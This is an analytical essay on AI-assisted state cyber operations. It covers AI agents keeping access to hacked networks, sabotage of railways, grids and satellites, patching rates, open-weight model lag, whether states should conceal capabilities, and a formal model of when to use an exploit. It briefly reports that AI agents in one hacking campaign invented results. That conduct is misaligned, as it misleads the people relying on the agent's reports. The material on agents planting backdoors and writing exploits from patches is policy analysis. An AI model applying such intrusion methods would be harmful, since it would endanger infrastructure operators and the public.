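### Keeping a way back in

A state that wants to be able to disrupt a network when it chooses has to gain access beforehand. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing for sabotage, because the targets made little sense for spying. Their warning did not depend on any use of AI.

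Intruders lose this kind of access over time as administrators change passwords, install updates that remove flaws, and replace old servers that contain backdoors. A team with access to a hundred networks has to check them all without drawing attention to any. Bahrami and colleagues expect an AI system to do this continuously, watching each target for changes and opening several routes so that losing one does not end its access. This would be a real advantage, provided the checks did not expose the intruder.

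There are hints that hackers use AI agents to prepare access for later use. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the model created a new user account in a victim's system so that the hackers could return, and Anthropic found signs that the hackers handed lasting access to other teams. But the campaign seems to have been meant to collect intelligence. Outsiders usually cannot tell how hackers will use their access, which also makes the scans of Taiwanese energy companies hard to interpret. Lee argues that China's activity in Taiwan's networks is espionage on an industrial scale. A planner in Taipei would still have to consider that access to an energy company could one day be used for something other than espionage.

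### Why entering a network does not stop a railway

An agent that took over the office network of a national railway could read the payroll and the directors' emails, and perhaps delete them. The trains would still be running, and the agent would have to get past several barriers to reach the signals.

It first has to reach the operational technology. Railways often keep this technology on a separate network with few connections to the office network, and an old signal box may have no connection at all.

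Once inside a rail or power network, an intruder has to work out how the equipment is set up. Office computers around the world mostly run the same few operating systems, so an exploit that works in one company often works in another. Signalling systems and substations use equipment from many manufacturers, some of it decades old, and engineers configure each site for its own tracks or power lines. A message that opens a circuit breaker at one substation may do nothing at another, and the intruder may need the site's own drawings to learn which breaker supplies which building.

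The physical result of a command is harder still to predict. Engineers design railway signals to turn red when something fails, so a crude attack stops trains and delays passengers. Traffic lights often have a separate device that switches them to flashing if two crossing roads would otherwise both get a green light. An attacker who wants to cause more than delays has to defeat these protections too.

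Serious sabotage needs rehearsal on a copy of the victim's equipment, because testing a blackout on the real grid would reveal the plan. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges before its discovery in 2010, reportedly practised on centrifuges of the same type. An AI model can read the manuals in minutes and may be able to simulate some of the equipment, but it cannot learn from a manual about later changes made on site, such as a relay that a technician rewired.

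Finally, the victim can work around or repair the damage. Railway staff can pass instructions by radio, and engineers can operate breakers by hand and reinstall wiped computers from backups. A military headquarters that loses its satellite link may have a landline, another satellite or a motorcycle courier. The attacker has to cause enough harm before these measures take effect, or disrupt them too.

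Russia's attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, shows how well a disruption can work when most of these obstacles are absent. Ukraine's armed forces were among the users of Viasat's KA-SAT network. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders who had entered through a badly configured remote-access device reached the part of the network that managed customers' modems. Viasat says they sent legitimate management commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe went offline at about the same time.

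The modems were nearly identical, and Viasat had built a central system for sending them all commands, so the attackers did not need to study thousands of different sites. The attack was also well timed, coming at the start of the war. But it spread well beyond Ukraine, and thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote monitoring, though they kept turning. The satellite was undamaged, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first called the attack a huge loss of communications. He later explained that the army had relied mainly on landlines, with the satellite service as a backup, so the military effect was smaller than his first remark had suggested.

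The attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid involved more site-specific work. Before the blackout of December 2015, Russian hackers spent at least six months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies. They stole engineers' credentials and learned to use the control software. On the day of the attack, they opened the breakers remotely while the operators watched the cursors move on their screens. About 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers had also sabotaged the equipment for closing the breakers remotely, so workers drove to the substations and closed them by hand. Power was back within about six hours.

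A year later the same group automated more of the job. Its malware, Industroyer, sped up the attack by sending commands directly to the equipment in a transmission substation near Kyiv. This time the power went out for about an hour. Analysts at the security company Dragos later concluded that the hackers had intended to do far more damage. The malware also tried to disable a protective device, apparently so that equipment would be damaged when engineers restored the power, but that part failed because of a programming mistake.

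In October 2022 the group caused another outage, on a day when Russian missiles were hitting power stations and substations across Ukraine. The missiles, rather than the cyberattack, made Ukraine's power shortage last through the winter. The security company Mandiant found that the hackers had used commands already built into the control software and might have developed this part of the attack in as little as two months. Human hackers were therefore already getting faster, and AI may speed them up further. An AI model has already completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment from start to finish.

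### Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The city briefly lost power as they came in. Bahrami and colleagues count the blackout as a case of a cyber operation working predictably and on time, which had been rare. They add that it was a single operation against a much weaker opponent, so nobody knows whether the United States could repeat it. Cutting the power may have reduced casualties, but special forces still had to capture Maduro in person.

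Claude was reportedly available on classified Pentagon networks through Palantir's software during that operation. Its role is unclear, and Bahrami and colleagues cite no evidence that it was involved in the blackout. An analyst may have used it to summarise reports about Caracas while others cut the power using older methods.

Iran has suffered more cyber sabotage than almost any other country, and Bahrami and colleagues attribute much of it to Israel. In July 2021 malware wiped Iranian railway computers and, by their account, paralysed trains across the country. Hackers disabled about 80% of Iran's more than 4,300 petrol stations that October, and about 70% of them in December 2023. In June 2022 hackers reached the control system of a steelworks in Khuzestan and spilled molten steel, after checking on the plant's cameras that no workers were in the way.

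These cases are evidence that cyber operations can disrupt transport and damage a factory. The railway malware attacked backend computers rather than the signals, which can be a shortcut because a railway that cannot use its computers may have to stop its trains even if the track still works. But these attacks were built for particular targets, and the steelworks attack required detailed knowledge of the plant's Siemens controllers. The railway, steelworks and first petrol-station attacks also happened before AI agents could carry out an intrusion.

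Four days after Israel's first airstrikes in the 12-day war of June 2025, hackers erased data at Bank Sepah, which pays Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The next day they drained $90 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex and sent it to addresses from which nobody could recover it. AI had an acknowledged role in processing intelligence and choosing bombing targets during the war, but that is not evidence that it was used to break into the bank.

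The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking American officer, said that cyber and space units had acted first and disrupted Iran's communications and sensors, but he did not say how. Anonymous sources cited by CPO Magazine said that the military kept using Claude during the attacks even though the defense secretary had already announced a ban on it. The Pentagon's technology chief has described two uses for the model, summarising large amounts of information and planning logistics, and none of these accounts shows that AI carried out a cyberattack on Iran.

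Iran's hackers have looked for softer targets. In August 2026, after cyberattacks on American water infrastructure, the United States imposed sanctions on six hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry (Uren, 2026, *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*). Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* explains that a small wastewater plant is hardly worth a skilled team's time, but an attacker with AI can try many in parallel, so such plants may attract more hackers in future. In the near term, AI could more plausibly increase disruption this way than through a precise attack on a well-guarded command link. These attacks would be hard to aim at particular targets, however, since the attacker would take whichever plants happened to be badly protected.

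### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offers a theory of why so many of these operations disappoint. He argues that hackers depend on someone else's system and have to work inside it unnoticed, so they face a trade-off between speed (how quickly an operation produces its effect), intensity (how much harm it does) and control (how well the attacker can steer the system and limit the consequences). Improving one tends to make the other two worse.

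An attacker who works quickly has less time to study the target, so the effects are likely to be small or unpredictable. Greater harm takes longer to prepare, which gives defenders more chances to detect the operation. Careful control also takes time and usually means leaving some targets alone. As a result, cyber operations are, in Maschmeyer's words, "too slow, too weak, or too volatile" to be of much strategic use.

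The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 was well controlled, but it took months to prepare and lasted only hours. NotPetya, the malware that Russian hackers released in 2017 through a Ukrainian accounting program, was far more intense, but it spread around the world and infected companies in Russia. The Viasat attack fits this trade-off a little less well. It was large and perfectly timed, but its effect on German wind turbines suggests that the attackers either could not confine it to Ukraine or did not care to.

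Bahrami and colleagues think AI can ease Maschmeyer's trade-off. They accept that cyber operations have a disappointing record but blame it on human limits. A team can study only so many targets, write so many exploits and watch so many footholds. An AI system could do all of this at once, adapting to each target without the delay of careful human work. If the defenders repaired one flaw, it would use another. They leave open whether this would remove the trade-off or only let attackers get more of everything before it applies.

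In their boldest argument, Bahrami and colleagues compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Suppose that every attack on a grid causes a six-hour blackout. One attack a year would keep the grid down less than 0.1% of the time, but one every six hours would keep it down continuously, even though each blackout is temporary. They conclude that a sufficiently fast AI campaign could make reversible damage effectively permanent, and so have effects comparable to bombing.

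The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the second attack being as easy as the first. After a blackout, engineers disconnect remote access, change passwords and run the substations by hand. An AI system with a thousand more exploits for the control software can't use them while that software is switched off. The paper's model of a repeatable attack is the one on Iran's petrol stations, which went down twice in 26 months. The paper compares the repeat attack to a nuclear second strike, but that term means retaliation by a state that has survived a first strike, and these hackers had not suffered one.

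AI has clearly made it faster to break into networks. GTG-1002's agents did in hours what would have taken a team much longer, and the intrusion into Taiwan took four days. How much this shortens a whole operation depends on how much of its time goes to getting in. If attackers needed four months to get into a power grid's network and eight more to learn the equipment and rehearse, cutting the first stage to a week would reduce the total from 12 months to just over eight. To reduce it to weeks, AI would also have to speed up the learning and rehearsal, and no published operation shows it doing that on real equipment.

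The evidence on control is mixed. GTG-1002's agents invented results and, according to Uren, were error-prone and noisy. The Taiwan system was better at correcting its own mistakes. Uren's best example of progress is SilkParasite, a group that spies on Central Asian governments. The security company Bitdefender links it to China with medium confidence. The group has built seven malware families in several programming languages and regularly changes its infrastructure, so that the discovery of one tool does not expose the others. Placeholder encryption keys and leftover test functions suggest that AI helped write the code.

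SilkParasite appears to have used its gains from AI to improve its stealth, and people still do the spying. This supports the modest version of Bahrami and colleagues' argument, because the group has more tools and better discipline at the same time. The case does not show whether AI could keep control of an attack meant to do great harm, where a mistake might cut power to an ally or a hospital.

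Their argument has the least support on intensity. They acknowledge that there is no complete public example of a strategic cyber campaign enabled by AI. Unit 42, a security research team, traced a smaller campaign to a Chinese-speaking hacker with no stated link to a government. Even in that campaign, the confirmed damage came from manual work, although AI searched for targets and vulnerabilities on its own.

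The paper describes Israel as the state closest to having a strategic cyber weapon, and credits AI with helping it maintain access to so many Iranian systems at once. The evidence for AI's role is indirect. The paper cites Israel's use of AI to choose bombing targets, and a large language model that Israel's signals intelligence unit trained on Arabic, although Iran's main language is Persian.

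## How long an advantage in AI hacking lasts

Premises 3 and 6 assume, though the list doesn't say so, that an advantage in AI hacking lasts long enough for a state to bargain with it. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, and its bombs worked just as well after the Soviet Union built its own. Exploits are less durable because a victim can disable one by installing a patch, and a rival that obtains an equally good model can use it to search its own networks for flaws. How quickly patches and rival models erode a lead depends heavily on the target.

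### Do attackers always win?

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. Many officials believe it favours attackers in cyberspace, because defenders have to protect everything while attackers "need only succeed once", as Withers (2025) puts it in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Modern software contains too many flaws for anyone to find and fix them all.

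Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, objects that there is no single balance between attack and defence across cyberspace. She compares the benefit of attacking, minus its cost, with the benefit of defending, minus its cost. The result applies only to a particular operation between particular opponents. Skilled labour is the largest cost on both sides, so much depends on how well each organisation manages complicated technology. Attacking a bank that scans its machines constantly and updates them within a day takes much more skilled labour than attacking a ministry that has lost track of its servers, even if both run the same software.

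Slayton's main example is Stuxnet. She estimates that it probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the Iranian nuclear programme by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence, because the attackers needed to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, and engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down. An AI model that reads code quickly does little to reduce that expense. But Slayton also warns against complacency. Both sides valued the nuclear programme far more than they spent on the fight over it, so a determined state may still pay for an attack that costs it more than it costs the target.

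One success may be enough for a spy, but a saboteur who is waiting for a crisis has to avoid being detected even once before it begins.

AI reduces the labour needed both to attack and to defend, and theory alone can't settle which it reduces more. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) found nine arguments in the literature that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. The events of 2026 are more informative.

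### Repair

People recorded far more vulnerabilities in 2026 than ever before. By 9 November the public catalogue of known flaws had gained 93,450 entries for the year, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the total passed 100,000 by the middle of the month, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Because that share has barely changed while the number of recorded flaws has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

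A state with a secret stock of exploits starts to lose some of them whenever other people find and report the same flaws. It loses them completely only when its targets install the patches, and they are doing so slowly.

The best public record of the delay between finding and fixing software flaws is Anthropic's ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November it listed 7,349 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn findings, which left 5,276. The ledger marked 217 of these as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. In the previous two months, Anthropic's models had found nearly 12,000 more candidate flaws, while the number of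 recorded fixes had risen by 15.

The true rate of repair is higher than 4%. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a newer count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws, or about 12%. Maintainers are unlikely to have tripled their output in four weeks, so Anthropic's ledger probably records fixes late. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger covers only open-source software and omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

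Some of the reported flaws also turn out not to be flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reviewed 34 of the reports he had received from Anthropic. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had not yet decided on the other nine. There are not enough people to do this checking. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which the company's reviewers had checked about 6,000.

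Well-staffed companies have done much better. After gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches, The Next Web reported. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

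Publishing a patch creates a new danger, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This used to require rare expertise. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits for eight of the flaws. Working from 21 Windows kernel patches without the source code, it produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a similar test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 exploited Firefox flaws whose fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

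Attackers were getting faster before AI could do any of this. According to figures cited in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), attackers began using widely exploited flaws about two months after disclosure in 2018–19 and five days after it in 2023. Organisations have not sped up their patching to match. The credit-rating company Moody's found that even flaws under attack typically take three months to patch, according to an Infosecurity Magazine headline from October 2026.

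Old industrial equipment is the slowest to patch. A power company can't restart the controller of a running turbine whenever a patch arrives. It waits for planned maintenance, which may come once a year, and tests the patch first because a faulty update could do more damage than an attack. The manufacturers of its older controllers may have stopped writing patches or gone out of business. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would cut the time it gives maintainers before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, partly because other AI models increasingly find the same flaws. But it promised to agree on separate schedules where software is hard to update, as it is in critical infrastructure.

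This supports premise 2, since the equipment a state would most like to threaten stays vulnerable longest. It is much weaker support for a lasting advantage, because if a flaw stays open for ten years, any state or criminal gang that finds it can use it. The state making the threat probably has the same old controllers in its own substations.

### Copying

On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

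AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, soon repeated it, at least in writing exploits. An Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compares the model's ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview, which was five months old. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than the six months at the low end of Anthropic's April estimate.

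These lags compare models that their developers have announced. A government with access to a secret model may be further ahead, and a rival's best closed model may be closer behind than any it releases openly. Having a copy of a model also doesn't guarantee the skill to use it well. Blanco reports that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai released its parameters. But a month is a short time, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker ran on private computers.

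The leaders keep improving their models while others catch up. By the time GLM-5.3 matched April's Mythos Preview, OpenAI was about to release models that could break into Zero Energy. A producer state might therefore stay half a year ahead indefinitely, which is long enough to break into many networks and leave backdoors. Those backdoors could extend its advantage beyond the six months, but the access decays, and by then the rival has a model good enough to help it look for the intruders.

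Developers can try to keep hacking skill out of the models they give away. Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and published its parameters in November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so most of the gain survived. This is what one would expect if hacking ability comes largely from general programming skill, as Carlini and colleagues found with Mythos Preview. By contrast, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories, including Z.ai, tuning their open-weight models to do better at cyber tasks.

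Sources disagree about how much of this catching up is imitation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice.

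If the American official is right, the United States could lengthen its lead by policing who uses its models. Blocking requests about hacking would not be enough, since a rival could distil ordinary programming skill and gain much of the hacking ability with it. If distillation is only one cause of Chinese progress, even a complete block would extend the lead for only a limited time. Chinese laboratories have their own researchers, and Moonshot's jump from 33% to 81% in one generation is hard to attribute to copied answers without evidence, which nobody has published.

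### What money can buy

Withers makes the best case that rich attackers could keep an advantage even after everyone has good models. Older security tools cost almost nothing to run, so a defender could use them on every machine it owned, but a frontier model needs a lot of computing power and does better the longer it runs. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex with a limit of two million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) could handle tasks that take a person about three hours. When the limit was raised to ten million, it could handle tasks that take ten and a half hours.

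The defender's costs then grow with the size of its network, while an attacker can spend its whole budget on one part. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. At that price, an organisation that depends on 500 programs would pay about $10 million to search them all, and would have to start again when a better model came out. An attacker could search just one of them for about $20,000. Withers expects that whoever spends more will keep finding flaws in complex software, so a bigger budget would continue to help the attacker.

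Mistakes also hurt attackers less than defenders. If an automated defence wrongly shuts down a hospital's records system, the hospital suffers, but an attacker whose agent fails can usually try another target. Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance. He gives more space to the possibility that it will favour attackers because that would be so destabilising, not because he predicts it.

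Defenders can share the cost of finding flaws, which weakens the cost argument. If the makers of those 500 programs each search their own code once, all their customers benefit. Only an organisation with its own software, such as a military command system, has to pay for the whole search itself. By Withers' own figures, the cost of a given level of AI ability has also fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. The quickest attack on Zero Energy cost about $50, so wealth hardly limits who can attack that kind of network, and its owner could afford to run the same test every night.

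Rich defenders can also get the best models before attackers do. Project Glasswing was based on this idea. According to Fasano and colleagues, its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models reached malicious users. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". That is believable for Firefox, which has a large security team and updates itself on most people's computers, but it may not hold for a water company with one technician. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will gain in the short term and defenders in the long term.

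Early access gives a producer state an advantage, since its companies can secure their own systems first. But those fixes also limit what its own hackers can do. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, people in Beijing and Moscow get the update too, and American spies can no longer use that flaw against them. A government that uses its lead to protect its own companies therefore loses some of the attacks it might have threatened other states with.

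### Estonia's answer

A small state can't match a producer state's models or outspend it on defence. Estonia has faced this problem since 2007, when it suffered what Raieste and colleagues call the first national-scale cyberattack. Their paper, written by Estonian officials, company experts and academics, sets out a national doctrine for a country whose attackers will always have more resources. Under this doctrine, the country accepts that some attacks will succeed and tries to make them "non-decisive", so that the attacker gains too little to justify the attack.

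Under the plan, the government first chooses the few functions whose loss would endanger lives, the financial system, public order or the state itself, and rehearses a fallback for each. It makes the services that the rest of the digital state relies on for trust so hard to break that attacks aren't worth the effort. Other organisations must meet a minimum standard, and a regulator can suspend unsafe services. Because an attack may now take only hours, defenders receive legal authority in advance to act at once, and somebody reviews their decisions afterwards. The government also trains reservists and students to help in a crisis.

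The last part of the doctrine is to tell the public the truth quickly. Raieste and colleagues think most campaigns against democracies aim to make the country look broken to its own citizens. If people know what has failed and can see the fallback working, the attacker gains less.

Unlike a patch, a rehearsed fallback works whichever flaw the attacker used, and it does not become obsolete when a better model appears. If a clinic can treat patients from paper records for a week, an enemy with a six-month lead in AI has less to threaten it with. The doctrine fits Slayton's definition well because it lowers the benefit of an attack as well as raising its cost.

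The doctrine is still a plan, and no large AI-run campaign has tested it. It also suits some conflicts better than others. A six-hour blackout may be long enough for an invading army, even if the city has practised for one and can get through it.

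## Why states would hide their strongest AI capabilities

If Premise 4 is right, states will hide their strongest AI. Whether this benefits them depends on what they hide. A state with a powerful model has at least four secrets: that the model exists, how capable it is, which software flaws it has found, and which networks the state's hackers have entered. The state can reveal one of these and keep the others secret. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview without describing most of the flaws the model had found.

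A model's existence is probably the hardest of these to hide for long, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, enough electricity to run them and a large staff, some of whom will change jobs. While the model stays secret, rivals don't know there is anything to steal, distil or threaten with sabotage. Even if they find out, they can't do much quickly except build a similar model themselves.

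A model's capabilities are easier to hide than its existence, because a government can admit to having the model without revealing what it can do. A rival that learned of these capabilities might patch its software faster or disconnect some of its equipment, but this could take months or years and would only partly protect it.

The other two secrets can become useless within days. Once a rival knows about a flaw, it can look for a repair or switch off the affected feature. If it learns that intruders are in a network, its administrators can start removing them without waiting for a patch, and the traces they find may show which flaw let the intruders in.

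### When a secret capability is worth revealing

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the country comes under nuclear attack, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't told anyone about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares this with the real problem of "clandestine" military capabilities, which may stop working altogether once the enemy knows about them. The film's machine would still work if the enemy knew about it, as would a new tank, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw might not.

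Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states sometimes do better to reveal such capabilities, although scholars had mostly assumed that states would keep them secret. The choice depends on how unique the capability is and how easily the adversary can respond. A state with five ways of tracking an enemy's ships can reveal one and still track them if the enemy counters it. It can also reveal that it knows of a weakness that the enemy would need ten years to repair. It should hide a capability that has no substitute and that the enemy could quickly counter.

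Two American cases from the early 1980s show why a state might hide one capability and reveal another. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command and control. The Americans kept it secret because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. This disclosure was less risky because the Americans had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures and codes.

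The main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines, which Long describes in the *International Security* podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the Americans could find these submarines, which gave them a warning of war they could hardly get any other way. The Americans also thought the Soviets could easily fix the problem, so they guarded the secret closely. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, gave it away. The Soviets then built missiles with a much longer range and kept the submarines close to home, where they could protect them.

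The United States eventually recovered some of its ability to find Soviet submarines. By the 1980s it was confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter ones even if they knew a good deal about how the Americans tracked them. Admirals began to discuss submarine tracking in testimony to Congress. A former official told two scholars that the aim was to show the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

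A state that boasts of its best AI model is unlikely to persuade a rival to stop trying to catch up, because the lead may be short. Chinese open-weight models have been reaching the level of the best American ones in about half a year.

Green and Long's reasoning implies that the safest software flaws to reveal are those in equipment that takes longest to repair, such as old controllers in power stations. RAND, an American research organisation, found that makers of industrial control systems issued minor updates every 178 days on average, compared with every 20 days for mobile phones. A government could describe such a flaw privately to a rival and still use it the following year. But the rival might use the flaw against the government's own power stations.

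The benefit of revealing a capability also depends on timing. Long expects a state fighting for its survival to simply use whatever it has. Revealing a capability in a crisis may frighten the other side into backing down, but that side can then repair the weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. He therefore thinks revealing works best in peacetime, when a state can influence what its rival builds over many years. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that partly revealing a capability may lead rivals to spend money on defences against something they only half understand. With AI hacking this could backfire, because a rival that replaces its old controllers out of vague fear will also be better protected against real attacks.

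### Showing the effect and hiding the method

Green and Long suggest that deception can let a state avoid choosing between revealing a capability and hiding it, at least for a while. In the 1980s the Soviets knew that American stealth aircraft were hard to see on radar. The United States apparently fed them false information about how the aircraft worked, and as late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise recommends convincing rivals that a weapon can do its job while hiding the technical details.

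Cyber capabilities are harder than aircraft to demonstrate without revealing how they work. The Soviets had no stealth bomber to take apart, but a state that switches off a rival's substation to demonstrate its skill leaves the rival with the substation, its logs and probably some of the malware. Investigators may need months to reconstruct what happened, and a careful intruder can delete evidence, but the demonstration still gives them something to investigate. Publishing a model's test scores is safer, although a high score in a simulated network is weak evidence of what the state could do to a real substation.

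Secrecy also has drawbacks for the state that keeps a capability hidden. Holmes warns that a weapon tends to disappoint if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes. The organisers ask them to assume that these programmes exist and will work, which one of them called "magic pixie dust". A commander who knows a hacking tool only as an assumption in a war game will plan badly around it. An AI model that behaves differently from one network to the next would presumably take more practice than most weapons.

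### Revealing in a crisis

Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more hopeful about crises than Long is. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published their study, *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, in December 2024. They use a mathematical model of two states bargaining without full knowledge of each other's strength, and find three situations in which revealing a secret weapon makes sense.

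If a weaker state has misjudged the balance of power, a much stronger one can reveal a hidden weapon instead of sending ships or bombers. When two states are about equally strong and one is gambling, the other can reveal a weapon to make it reconsider. A state can also use a new weapon to repair its reputation after doing badly in another war. One prediction is that Russia will show off new technology for this reason, since its army's performance in Ukraine has lowered NATO's opinion of it.

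All three depend on the rival noticing the weapon and understanding what it means. The study's examples include hypersonic missiles, which other governments can watch in flight and which still work after they have been seen. A software exploit is much harder to notice. If a railway's signalling computers crash during a crisis, engineers first have to rule out an ordinary fault, then find the intruder, then work out which government sent it. The state could claim responsibility, but others claim attacks they didn't carry out. Jensen and colleagues warn that revealing a weapon too early gives an adversary time to develop countermeasures, which for an exploit may be a few lines of code.

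Demonstrating a capability during a crisis could still work if the stronger side needs only a short delay, or if it can use its temporary advantage to secure a lasting concession. If the rival withdraws its troops and signs an agreement, patching its systems afterward won't reverse either.

### When to use an exploit and when to wait

A state that hides an exploit must also decide when to use it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) offers a simple model of this choice, in which an attacker has one exploit against a target. Using the exploit may reveal it, but if the attacker waits too long, the target may find and fix the flaw anyway.

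The model divides time into periods, such as years. The attacker knows the stakes in the current period and how likely high and low stakes are in general, but not when they will come. Axelrod and Iliev call the probability that an unused exploit survives to the next period its persistence, P, and the probability that a used one does its stealth, S. A gain in the next period is worth a fraction w of the same gain now. The attacker picks a threshold and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. Let p be the probability that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and G the average stakes when they do.

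With probability p, then, the attacker gains G and keeps the exploit with probability S. Otherwise, it gains nothing and keeps the exploit with probability P. If V is the value of owning the exploit,

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

and solving for V gives

V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S)).

Suppose the stakes are like the roll of a die, from 1 to 6 with equal chances, and that w = 0.95 and S = 0.3. The table gives the exploit's value for each threshold, first when unused exploits nearly always survive and then when 40% of them are lost every period.

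| Use the exploit when the stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.95 | Value if P = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 2 | 5.45 | 4.99 |
| 3 | 5.89 | 4.84 |
| 4 | 6.15 | 4.37 |
| 5 | 6.04 | 3.49 |
| 6 | 4.99 | 2.09 |

When P is 0.95, the attacker does best to wait for a 4 or higher, which means striking in half of all periods while the exploit lasts. The exploit is then worth about 6.15. When P falls to 0.6, the attacker does best to strike on a 2 or higher, or in five out of six periods while the exploit lasts, and the value drops to 4.99. An attacker that always strikes is unaffected by the change in P because it never leaves the exploit unused.

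Under the formula, using the exploit now lowers the attacker's chance of still having it next period from P to S, which reduces the attacker's expected future gains by w(P − S)V. In the example, this loss is 3.80 when P is 0.95 and 1.42 when P is 0.6. The attacker should use the exploit whenever the stakes are higher than the loss.

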